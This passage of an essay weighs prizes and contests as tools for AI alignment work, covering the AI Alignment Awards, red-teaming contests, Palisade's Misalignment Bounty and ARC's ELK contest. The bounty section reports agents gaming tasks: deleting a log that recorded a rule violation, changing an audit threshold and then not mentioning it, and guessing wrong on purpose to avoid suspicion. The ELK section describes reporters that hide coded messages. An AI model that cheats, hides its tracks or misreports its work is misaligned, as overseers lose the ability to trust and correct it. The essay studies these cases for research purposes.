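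Each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points on single-area problems and raised it by about 2.2 on problems that combined several areas. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the 2.2 is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1, so the true effect on multi-area problems could easily be zero. It is safer to conclude that a crowd does harm when everyone knows how to approach the problem and little or no harm when nobody does. Kudymowa and colleagues likewise recommend a large and diverse group of contestants for problems where the right approach is uncertain.

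Boudreau and colleagues studied TopCoder's elite division, so the extra people in a room were also very good programmers. Their results don't show what happens when the extra entrants are beginners.

### How well alignment problems fit

Alignment seems to fit the first premise. Few people have worked on it, so most people who might have a good idea must be outside the field. There is also no agreed method, and a crowd did best at TopCoder when that was the case.

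The main doubt is whether outsiders can contribute without years of preparation. In a 2022 study of a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that there might be no tractable questions for them to work on. It also warned that experts from other disciplines might find existing alignment work arcane or bad and consider their own approaches much better. A chemist or a physicist could understand InnoCentive's short problem statements because a company had already separated one small problem from a larger project and specified what would count as a solution. Alignment researchers have done this for only a few questions.

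The InnoCentive results are therefore a better argument for inviting mathematicians, economists and decision theorists than for inviting beginners. A decision theorist already has tools that alignment researchers may lack, while a student new to research has a fresh perspective but may not have the tools to apply it.

The fourth premise is also a problem. InnoCentive's clients could judge a chemical method against criteria they had set in advance, and TopCoder could run the programs, but contests on alignment theory usually depend on experts reading prose. If the judges' scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of the entry they choose is r times the figure in the table. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner among 1,000 entries has an expected quality of 1.62, about the same as a sponsor who judged perfectly would get from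 a dozen entries.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23 tested the argument for open contests on two hard problems. The first was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a system trained on a game in which a coin always sits at the far right of the screen may learn to run to the right, and keep doing so when somebody moves the coin. The second was the shutdown problem, or how to design a system that lets people turn it off and otherwise does its job well.

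The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards told people who had never done alignment research that they were "our main target audience". Entrants wrote a proposal of up to 500 words and could attach supporting material. The contest advertised prizes of up to $100,000, but its announcement said that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy paid for the contest, and its records list a $75,000 grant for the part on shutdown.

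The organisers wanted to find promising researchers, make the two problems better known and make some progress on them. They didn't expect a newcomer to solve either one. After they extended the deadline to May 2023, they had 118 submissions, and they gave seven final prizes:

| Winner | Problem | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 |
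| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 |
| Ethan Perez and three colleagues | Shutdown | $6,000 |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 |

These add up to $61,000, and no entry came close to the $100,000 maximum.

Thornley proved that, under some common assumptions about rational choice, a more useful agent will be in more situations where it tries either to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button or to make them press it. Thornley then chose to give up one of these assumptions, completeness, which rules out cases where an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after one of them gets slightly better. Thornley proposed training agents to have this kind of gap in their preferences between earlier and later shutdown.

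Snyder's entry was an impossibility proof. It begins with two rules that seem sensible for an agent that is meant to be indifferent to being shut down:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the better average result.
- If one action gives a better result than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

Snyder showed that no agent can always follow both rules without going round in a circle. Four actions are enough, as in this example with made-up numbers:

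| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B, because A has the same chance of shutdown and a higher average. The second makes it prefer B to C, because 1 is more than 0 and 9 is more than 8. It prefers C to D by the first rule and D to A by the second, so its preferences form a cycle.

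This is the kind of entry that an open search is meant to find. It's short, it requires little knowledge of AI, and a judge can check it in minutes. One of the judges, Nate Soares, expected it to be useful for analysing other proposals.

Entries on the other problem produced no result as definite. John Wentworth, another judge, wrote that Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Wentworth found an idea in de Font-Reaulx's entry new and interesting but said it had little technical development, and a reader of the results thought the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already done some work along the same lines. An $11,000 prize for an unpromising proposal makes sense if the sponsor is looking for promising people. But a sponsor who is recruiting cares about every able entrant, not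 just the best entry, so the third premise no longer applies.

The contest had mixed success at reaching outsiders. Some winning entries used ideas from neighbouring fields, as at InnoCentive. Thornley drew on a theorem by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and de Font-Reaulx on research into how people predict one another's preferences. But the organisers didn't need an open call to find Perez and three colleagues, whose entry was a large study that had used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers gave the money only to the other three.

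The contest's success at recruiting researchers depends on what entrants did afterwards. Thornley's summary ended with a promise to keep investigating, and de Font-Reaulx hoped to connect the work more closely with existing alignment research. Unsuccessful entrants may also have gained something. One commenter on the AI Alignment Awards results said the contest had "forced me to read more" about how complex the alignment problem is. A better test than these intentions and impressions would be to count how many of the 118 entries came from people new to the field, and how many of those people were still working on alignment a few years later.

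### The dispute over the judges

The judges were Soares, who ran a research organisation and was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge and first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization; Richard Ngo of OpenAI; and Wentworth. A machine-learning researcher named Jan complained about this choice in the comments on the contest announcement. A quick look at the judges' publications suggested that the four had one first-author paper between them at a leading machine-learning conference. Jan thought they were probably good judges, but that other machine-learning researchers would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but couldn't persuade a single senior person to take its ideas seriously.

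Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected established researchers to find the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community "pretty fishy", even if the judging was fair. He admitted his own contest raised some of the same concerns, but thought its more precise scoring and larger, more diverse panel reduced them.

The organisers replied that they had picked the judges for their knowledge of the two problems, which very few people had studied seriously. They considered the panel's credentials reasonable, if not outstanding, and several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans without calling them very strange. The contest wasn't mainly for established researchers. The organisers would have liked more precise criteria, but said nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write such criteria. Jan wasn't convinced,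 and guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he had described.

A researcher who had worked on corrigibility for years had another objection. He welcomed the attention to a neglected subject but thought it strange to expect progress from 500-word entries that undergraduates and graduate students might screen first. He said the organisers were running an essay contest. He associated two of the judges with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, wondered how they would treat more modest proposals, and offered to join the panel.

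The critics were probably right about established researchers, and the organisers were right that these weren't the people they wanted most. But judging by the InnoCentive evidence, experts in neighbouring fields are the outsiders most likely to win, and they are also the most likely to check who the judges are. A 500-word limit makes it easy for a student to enter, but it may make a professor think the sponsor isn't looking for serious work.

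### Contests for established researchers

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, has run contests aimed at people who already do machine learning. Its SafeBench competition, whose winners were announced in 2025, offered prizes for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Building benchmarks is ordinary work in machine learning, so entrants can also publish their benchmarks as papers and use them in an academic career, whether or not they win.

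This design follows a lesson from the Center's earlier prizes. Rethink Priorities reported in 2022 that those prizes had shown how much participation depends on whether a topic is within "mainstream" research. It advised waiting until a well-cited paper had formalised a problem before offering a huge prize for it. Both problems in the AI Alignment Awards came from published papers, but the organisers knew of only a handful of serious attempts to work on them, which meant few researchers already had a reason to care.

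A contest that stays close to mainstream research attracts more skilled entrants, and their work is easier to judge. But it loses part of the benefit of an open search, because people with the same training and incentives are likely to try similar things. Some of them would also have built a benchmark without the prize.

### Red-teaming contests

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it can be made to break its rules, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. It's probably the kind of AI safety work that requires the least background. Anyone who can type can try to mislead a chatbot, and it's usually clear whether the attempt worked. The sponsor also wants more than just the best entry, since each different weakness is worth knowing about.

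OpenAI ran such a contest for gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on the data-science competition site Kaggle. It drew more than 600 submissions, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by Durner, one of the prizewinners. Fifteen of the teams that won prizes or honourable mentions presented their work at an online symposium, some in the American morning and others in the European or Indian evening.

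Open contests can attract skilled people whom a company looking for security experts would probably not think to ask. Since September 2024, the security company Gray Swan has run Arena, a website where people compete for money by attacking AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a Melbourne lawyer outperformed everyone else on the first version of the site. Gray Swan relaunched the site in October 2026 with its largest competition so far, which offers $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

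The Arena's online chat group has about 15,000 members, but probably far fewer seriously attack models. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do the work has shrunk. In the first competition, contestants could break most models within about a day, and some within minutes. Since then, developers have made their models much harder to fool, and testing an agent that browses the web takes far more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

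The lawyer's success may therefore have been possible only for a short period, when the problem was new and nobody had much of a head start. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience. But Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges between its main competitions and offers training certificates. Fredrikson said the community would "definitely be shrinking" without a lot of work to keep people engaged.

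## How prizes change which problems seem important

The remaining claim in the 2011 post is that a prize changes what people think is important and possible. The author wanted to reach scientists and mathematicians, but some sponsors care more about reaching the public or the people who control money and policy. The effect on each audience needs its own test. If a prize influences researchers, more of them should move into its subject than into similar subjects without a prize. A change in public opinion should show up in surveys from before and after the prize, preferably ones that compare people who heard about it with similar people who didn't. For funders and politicians, the evidence would be a grant or law they would not have approved without the prize.

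Almost all the evidence is about researchers, probably because databases of papers make them easy to track.

### Growth after a recognition prize

The largest study is *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021). It covers 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It links each award to the topics its winner was known for, meaning those on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This produced 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines, about four per award.

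To estimate how each topic would have grown without a prize, Jin and colleagues matched it with five topics from the same discipline that hadn't won one. They used six measures of size and influence, and compared them in the year of the prize and each of the ten years before. As a group, the prizewinning topics did not differ significantly from their matches on any measure in any of those years. After the prize, they pulled ahead:

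| Measure | Lead in the tenth year | Average lead over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40% | 24% |
| Citations | 33% | 18% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% | 21% |
| Scientists who keep publishing on the topic | 55% | 31% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 37% | 23% |
| The discipline's most cited scientists | 47% | 29% |

The averages are the study's regression coefficients converted into percentages. They are a better guide to what a sponsor might get than the tenth-year figures in the study's abstract. About 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance, so the growth extended beyond a few famous topics but wasn't universal. Nearly half of the newcomers were at the start of their careers, so the topics weren't growing only by attracting established scientists from elsewhere.

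Topics grew much more after some prizes than after others. The best predictor of growth was how recently the winner had begun working on the topic. A one-standard-deviation increase in recency was associated with a 14.6% increase in the study's measure of citation growth. That measure was 5.3% higher for prizes that went mostly to one discipline, and only 1.9% higher for prizes that came with money.

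On this evidence, a sponsor who wants more people to study AI alignment should reward recent work and place the prize within an established discipline, such as computer science. The 2011 post suggested a general prize for contributions to understanding existential risks, which looks less promising because those contributions might come from fields as different as philosophy, virology and astronomy.

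However, Uzzi told Kudymowa and colleagues that the study covers only recognition prizes, whereas the 2011 post was mostly about inducement prizes. The study also included only prizes well known enough to appear in Wikipedia's list. The Corrigibility Research Fund gives recognition prizes too, but a new award from a small fund may not affect what other researchers do.

### Whether juries predict growth

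Matching topics on their past growth can't rule out that the prizewinning topic would have outgrown its match without the prize. Suppose two topics in chemistry have had the same number of papers, newcomers and leading scientists for ten years, and somebody in one of them has just published a method that will make hundreds of new experiments possible. A jury of chemists can see the method's promise before it affects publication counts, and gives the inventor a prize. The topic then grows faster than the other, as it would have done anyway.

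Jin and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Growth was greatest after prizes for recent work, which is the most likely to be still spreading. The gap also opened in the first year after the prize. Research usually takes longer than that to plan, carry out and publish, so some of the extra papers were probably under way before the announcement.

But there is some evidence that experts could not generally see the growth coming. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Before the prize, these topics had no more NIH money than their matches, and possibly slightly less. If experts had generally foreseen the growth, those who advise the NIH would probably have steered more money to these topics.

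Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal. Kudymowa and colleagues think the study's design brings the results "pretty close to causality", but that seems too generous, because a jury knows a lot that doesn't appear in publication counts.

A better test would use a sponsor who chose subjects without regard to their prospects. The Royal Agricultural Society of England came close to this between 1856 and 1872, when it rotated its prizes among three groups of technologies on a fixed three-year cycle. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas report that the prizes had a clearer effect on patents in those years, when the society couldn't favour whichever technology was already "hot". Kudymowa and colleagues report that the link between prizes and the number of patents was statistically significant only in that period.

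Patents also rose among agricultural inventors who never entered the competitions. Brunt and his co-authors think these inventors may have learned from the prize schedule which technologies would be profitable. This is the best evidence that a prize can change what people outside the contest work on. But the inventors were looking for products to sell, and no one can use a prize for alignment theory to find customers.

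### Inducement prizes and the direction of research

A more recent example is the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. Sigurdson studied it in a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Three essays on the impact of inducement prizes on innovation*, which Kudymowa and colleagues summarise. After the race, a journal published a special issue of articles by participants. Sigurdson compared the papers cited in these articles that were published before DARPA announced the prize with other robotics papers from the same period.

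The papers that participants had used received 18% more citations afterwards than the comparison papers, or 36% more when counting only journal articles. Sigurdson suggested that a public contest with an objective test helps a field recognise its best ideas. Anyone can see whether a vehicle has finished the course, so a method that gets it to the finish is hard to dismiss.

However, the standard errors were very large, and the study has the same weakness as the one on recognition prizes. Good engineers presumably cited those papers because the methods worked, and other engineers might have found that out without a race.

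The thesis also has evidence that the contest changed how participants worked. Over the next ten years, university professors who took part had about four more co-authors a year than similar professors who didn't, an increase of 31%. They also published about two more papers a year, and more of their co-authors came from other disciplines. Most of the new collaborators were not from other teams in the race, so participants may have learned to work across disciplines and kept doing so. Another possible explanation is that people who like collaborating were more likely to enter. The main result held when Sigurdson tried to account for this by comparing participants with the non-participants who had looked most likely to enter, and by leaving out the top teams.

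An alignment contest that put mathematicians and computer scientists on the same teams might have a similar effect. The effect on citations would be harder to reproduce, because most alignment research has no clear endpoint.

### Attention taken from neighbouring work

A prize for one person may also harm others working on the same problem. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart describe two possible effects. The prize might serve as an endorsement of the whole area and bring everybody in it more attention, or it might start a competition for attention that the winner's peers lose. Scientists have limited time to read, and they can use a prize to decide whose papers to read first. A prize may also make a question seem settled, or turn one paper into the standard reference, so that outsiders cite it and look no further.

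Reschke and colleagues tested this with appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives prestigious long-term funding to American biomedical researchers. They used keywords to find papers on the same subjects as the winners' work, then compared their citations with those of papers in other areas. On average, papers on the winners' subjects lost a substantial number of citations after the announcement. Scientists also left those subjects to look for opportunities elsewhere.

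A topic can grow while individual papers by people who didn't win fall behind in citations, so this result is compatible with the growth that Jin and colleagues found. Their study counted all the work on a topic, including new papers, while the Howard Hughes study followed citations to the non-winners' papers. The prizes also differed. A Howard Hughes appointment comes with years of research money, so a rival has good reason to expect the winner to dominate the area.

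The effect was weaker, or even reversed, in new and obscure areas. Kudymowa and colleagues note that for topics with very few citations, an appointment brought neighbouring papers more attention. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) studied the same appointments but looked at papers the winners had published beforehand. The prize gave these papers only a small, brief boost, which was significantly larger when their quality was uncertain or the winner had relatively low status.

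Much of the research on existential risk is new, outsiders find it hard to judge, and few of the people who do it are famous, so a prestigious prize could do more for this field than for an established one. *The missing Nobels*, a review of scientific prizes, points out that the attention a prize takes from neighbouring work also matters less if it goes to something better.

A prize can also change what the winner works on. The same review reports that Fields Medal winners publish less afterwards than comparable mathematicians but explore more new topics. A sponsor who gives a large award to a leading alignment researcher might therefore get less alignment research from that person.

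### Concentration among a few winners

If the same people keep winning, prizes may promote one group's view of what matters. Ma and Uzzi (2018) studied more than 3,000 scientific prizes and the careers of over 10,000 winners across more than a century. As Kudymowa and colleagues report, 64% of the winners had won at least two prizes and 14% had won five or more. By 2015 there were about twice as many prizes as scientific fields, yet the awards had become more concentrated within a closely connected elite. Knowing who a scientist's mentors and co-authors were helped predict whether that scientist would win several prizes.

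A prize can help an idea spread. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002. He said the prize had made his psychological findings more legitimate and increased the exchange of knowledge between psychology and economics, according to *Gender disparities in social and personality psychology awards from 1968 to 2021*. But a small, closely connected group can also favour its own members and overlook ideas from outside it.

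Prizes can spread a jury's mistakes about which problems are important. The risk is greater in a field as small as alignment, where jurors may have taught, employed or written papers with many of the likely winners. Newcomers would then learn from repeated awards which problems this group of jurors and winners considers important. That would save newcomers time if the group is right, but lead more people to make the same mistake if it's wrong.

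### Examples chosen for the public

Palisade Research designed its 2025 Misalignment Bounty to raise public awareness of AI risks as well as to collect evidence. It judged the 295 submissions by eight criteria. One was "viral potential", which meant that an example should be interesting enough for people to share. Turtayev and colleagues list the others:

- realistic AI capabilities
- a threat that non-experts can easily grasp
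- real harm or an ethical violation
- misbehaviour that arises without a contrived prompt
- novelty
- an explanation of two or three sentences
- plausibility

Palisade gave each prompt to an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, used another language model to search the records for misbehaviour, and then had people choose the winners.

The top award went to an example based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another. The agent's instructions were to work out the moves without writing a program. It wrote one anyway, triggered the game's cheating detector and tried to delete the file that recorded the violation.

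In another winning example, an agent had to audit a list of transactions, and a checking program rejected its report for finding too few suspicious ones. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000, then edited the total in the report. When asked how it had done the task, it didn't mention changing the threshold.

These stories are easy to understand, and Palisade published the submissions for others to examine. They show that such misbehaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a scenario until it met the criteria, which is different from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. Palisade also didn't test how the agent behaved when the wording changed.

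Suppose only one prompt in a thousand makes an agent cheat. If 295 people try 20 prompts each, they will test 5,900 prompts and can expect to find about six that work. Someone who sees only those six will think that agents cheat constantly. Rerunning the submissions, as Palisade did, helps remove flukes in which the agent misbehaved only once, but it doesn't correct for the thousands of prompts that entrants might have tried and discarded.

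Some of the winning prompts also made cheating tempting. In one, the agent had to guess a number between one and a million. According to the prompt, the judges would look at only one file, generally didn't review the logs, and would disqualify the agent if it admitted breaking the rules. The agent found the answer in a program it wasn't supposed to read, made one wrong guess to avoid looking suspicious, and then entered the right number. Turtayev and colleagues highlighted such suggestive wording in red in their report, but anyone who retells the story in a sentence or two will probably leave it out.

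The criteria also affect which problems the public hears about. Palisade preferred an AI system that disables its own shutdown mechanism to an "obscure" attack on the training process, because non-experts would understand it more easily. It also asked entrants to avoid well-known cases, such as cheating at chess. A dangerous problem that takes ten minutes to explain would do badly under these rules, as would a common one that everybody already knows about.

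A sponsor could reduce the problem by running two bounties. One would reward the examples that show the misbehaviour most clearly to the public. For the other, the sponsor would ask entrants to submit every prompt they tried, including those that failed, and would pay for careful estimates of how often the misbehaviour occurs.

Viral potential was also only the judges' prediction of how widely an example would spread. To find out whether the examples raised awareness, Palisade would have to count how many people saw them and test whether those people's views changed.

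### Contests about the future and global governance

Other sponsors have tried to interest the public by asking people to imagine the future. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI and nuclear weapons, held a worldbuilding contest in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to describe a hopeful world in 2045, in which AI systems as capable as people had existed for at least five years. The institute has since held a contest for creative work about superintelligence.

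The AI Futures Challenge 2026 was similar but smaller. Its announcement, *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building*, offered a grand prize of $5,000 and five awards of $1,000. The organisers wanted entries from young people, who needed no previous knowledge and could take a free 90-minute course.

Contests like these probably influence their entrants most. A student who takes a course and then spends a weekend describing a world with advanced AI thinks about the subject for far longer than someone who glances at the winning entry. Organisers could measure the effect cheaply by asking entrants the same questions before the contest, after it, and a year later.

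The Future of Life Award is a recognition prize, usually $50,000 per winner, for people who did a great deal for humanity and received little credit at the time. The first, in 2017, honoured Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. The award gives newspapers a true story about how close the world came to nuclear war. Its effect could be tested by checking whether more people know Arkhipov's name than before, and whether those who do are more worried about nuclear war.

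The Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden spent far more on its New Shape Prize of 2017–18. It offered $5 million for new models of global governance that could deal with problems such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction. The prize attracted about 2,700 entries from more than 120 countries, and three winners shared $1.8 million. That comes to about $670 per entry, roughly half what the ELK prize paid per entry.

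There seems to be no published measurement of how any of these contests or awards affected public opinion or policy. The number of entries shows that a contest reached people willing to enter, many of whom may already have cared about the subject. The most important audience for the New Shape Prize was governments, because only they could adopt a new system of global governance, but the foundation couldn't make them read the proposals it paid for.

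The best evidence on whether prizes influence funders is discouraging. Jin and colleagues found that NIH funding for prizewinning topics was about the same after the prize as before, even though more scientists moved into these topics. But the NIH is only one agency, and a private donor who reads about a prize can act much faster. Some contests have directly targeted a funder's beliefs, and these are easier to assess because the funder can say whether it changed its mind.

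### Cash and prestige

A huge purse may not be enough to make a neglected problem look important. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, McKinsey found only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and its number of online mentions. The Pulitzers had more mentions than any other American prize, though each was worth $10,000 at the time. However, a study of three aerospace prizes concluded that the purse helped with publicity.

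Online mentions also measure exposure rather than respect. People may talk about a large prize because they think it's a strange way to spend money, which is roughly how some machine-learning researchers reacted to the AI Alignment Awards. An outsider who knows only that a field offers a large prize may conclude that its supporters have to pay people to take it seriously. A larger prize could then lower the field's standing among the researchers it was meant to impress.

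This objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few people's reactions and their guesses about their colleagues. In the data on recognition prizes, topics whose prizes included money grew slightly more than topics whose prizes didn't. But those prizes were already well known, so they don't show what happens when a sponsor has money and no reputation.

The Nobel Prize also had to build its prestige. Reschke and colleagues describe the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's argument that much of it came from the prize's early winners. Scientists as admired as Planck, Einstein and Bohr raised the prize's standing by accepting it, and the prize could then raise the standing of later winners.

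A new prize for existential risk research could build its reputation by honouring eminent scientists first. But the Howard Hughes evidence suggests that a prestigious prize draws more attention to a winner's work when the winner is less well known. The sponsor may therefore have to spend the first few rounds establishing the prize before it can do much for the reputations of its winners.

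## Writing a winning condition and judging entries

A grant-maker can describe a goal loosely and adjust it as the work goes on. A prize sponsor has to fix the goal in advance, because entrants spend their own time trying to reach it. A good winning condition meets two requirements:

1. The sponsor can check whether an entry meets the condition, at a cost the sponsor can bear.
2. An entry that meets the condition gives the sponsor what it wants.

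A winning condition should describe what the sponsor wants and be possible to check, but it's easy to write one that meets only one of these requirements. "Make advanced AI safe" describes what many sponsors want, but nobody knows how to check whether an entry has done it. A computer can check "Score above 90% on this test" in seconds, but a high score may not be worth much.

### Netflix and the Moon

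In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It published about 100 million ratings for teams to learn from and kept others secret for the test. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Its software scored 0.9525, so a winner needed about 0.857. In 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with a score of 0.8567. A rival team got the same score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

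The Netflix Prize's winning condition took almost no effort to check, and nobody could dispute the result. But Netflix never used the winning system, which blended hundreds of models. Two of its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy hadn't seemed worth the work of deploying it. By then many customers were streaming films instead of renting DVDs, so the company could see what they watched and had less need to predict how many stars they would give. A $50,000 progress prize, awarded in 2007 for an improvement of 8.43%, was more useful to Netflix than the final push for the $1 million, because the company adopted two methods from the entry that won it.

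The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered a $20 million grand prize to the first privately funded team to land a spacecraft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition pictures. This condition was easy to check and very hard to fake, but the organisers extended the deadline several times, from 2012 to March 2018, before accepting that no team would launch in time.

Google still got some of what it wanted. According to XPRIZE, the teams raised more than $300 million, and several became space companies. In April 2019 SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, got a spacecraft to the Moon, but it crashed there. XPRIZE gave the team $1 million anyway. These results may satisfy a sponsor who wants to start an industry, but not one who needs a working lander.

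### Two prizes for removing carbon

Two prizes for taking greenhouse gases out of the air show how much the wording matters when the goal stays the same.

| | Virgin Earth Challenge | XPRIZE Carbon Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2007, by Richard Branson | 2021, with money from Elon Musk's foundation |
| Total prize money | $25 million | $100 million |
| Condition | A commercially viable design that would remove greenhouse gases every year for at least ten years, do no offsetting harm and contribute materially to a stable climate | Remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, estimate the cost of removing a million tonnes a year and show a route to billions |
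| Milestone payments | None | $5 million to student teams in 2021; $1 million each to 15 teams in 2022 |
| Entries | About 2,600 applications by 2011 | More than 1,300 teams |
| Outcome | 11 finalists, no winner; closed in 2019 | $50 million grand prize in April 2025, and smaller awards to other finalists |

Branson's condition was close to what he wanted, but his judges had no practical way to check it. They would have needed at least ten years to observe ten years of removal. A design's commercial viability also depended on whether anyone would pay for removing carbon dioxide, and in 2007 hardly anyone would. An inventor with an excellent machine could still have failed because governments hadn't put a high enough price on carbon.

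XPRIZE measured whether each team had removed the required amount of carbon dioxide within a year, and experts then judged whether its method could grow. Milestone payments helped teams that couldn't afford to build a plant before receiving any money. The grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland in India, where the rock reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater.

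Making the condition easier to check meant that meeting it proved less. XPRIZE asked a team to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but people emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, 40 million times as much. The winner showed that its method works on farms, but we still rely on expert estimates to judge whether it can affect the climate.

The wording can't explain the whole difference. XPRIZE offered four times as much money and launched 14 years later, when there was more technology to build on and companies had begun to pay for carbon removal. But more money would not have helped Branson's judges predict ten years ahead.

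### The ELK contest

A contest on alignment theory usually has nothing to measure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, found a way around this in early 2022, when it offered prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows, including things they cannot check.

ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor may contain information about what the thief did, because forecasting the video requires that information. But people who look at the forecast will see nothing wrong.

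The obvious remedy is to train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator answers from the information in the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and the training data contains no such cases because people wrote the answers. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, training therefore does not favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

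ARC's researchers study the problem as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter. The other tries to describe a possible world, even an unlikely one, in which that method produces a human simulator. If they succeed, the method has failed. For example, the second player can assume that translating the predictor's knowledge takes far more computation than imitating a person.

The contest turned this game into a winning condition that didn't require solving ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed the counterexamples that ARC already knew. A proposal won at least $5,000 if none of these defeated it, even if the judges could defeat it with a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

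Proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more show how the rule worked. In the diamond example, a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen, because the video is the same, while a direct translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding variation. The counterexample is a reporter that treats the predictor's state as a random number and uses it to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the video, so its answers vary without revealing what actually happened. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only an honourable mention.

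Other entrants suggested giving the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter if the answers helped that AI with some task, since true answers should be helpful. But a dishonest reporter could hide a coded message in its choice of words, and ARC thought this was so easy that it again gave only honourable mentions. Some entrants prevented this by stripping out the wording, or by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these versions, the judges had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in made-up facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

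### Results and judging of the ELK contest

By 14 January, ARC had 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. It awarded $70,000 for the best of them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. When the contest closed a month later, ARC had 197 proposals. Nobody won the $50,000. Apart from the honourable mentions, ARC gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, averaging about $7,800.

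The game worked fairly well as a way to check entries, because the judges could assess a proposal by reading and thinking about it, without running experiments. But the Alignment Research Center admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It didn't plan to correct any mistakes, because it had no time. The figures suggest that over 80% of the entries arrived in the second half, which may help explain this.

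The contest also got harder as it went on, because later proposals had to survive each new counterexample ARC published. An idea that could have won $5,000 in January could therefore win nothing if someone first had it in February.

More seriously, the judges had to understand each proposal before they could defeat it. One entrant argued in the comments on the results that no known counterexample applied to his fifth proposal. An organiser replied that they might have misunderstood it, restated it as they understood it, and explained why that version failed. The entrant answered with a more precise version, but the organiser found that it still left important details open. A proof or a computer program would have left less room for disagreement.

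A proposal's getting past the judges is also weak evidence that its method works, because it means only that a few clever people with limited time didn't think of a published objection that applied. The contest met the second requirement only because ARC had modest aims. ARC said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it was willing to pay for ideas it had already had. It paid $274,000 and didn't get a solution, so the same contest would have failed a sponsor who wanted one.

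### What became of ELK

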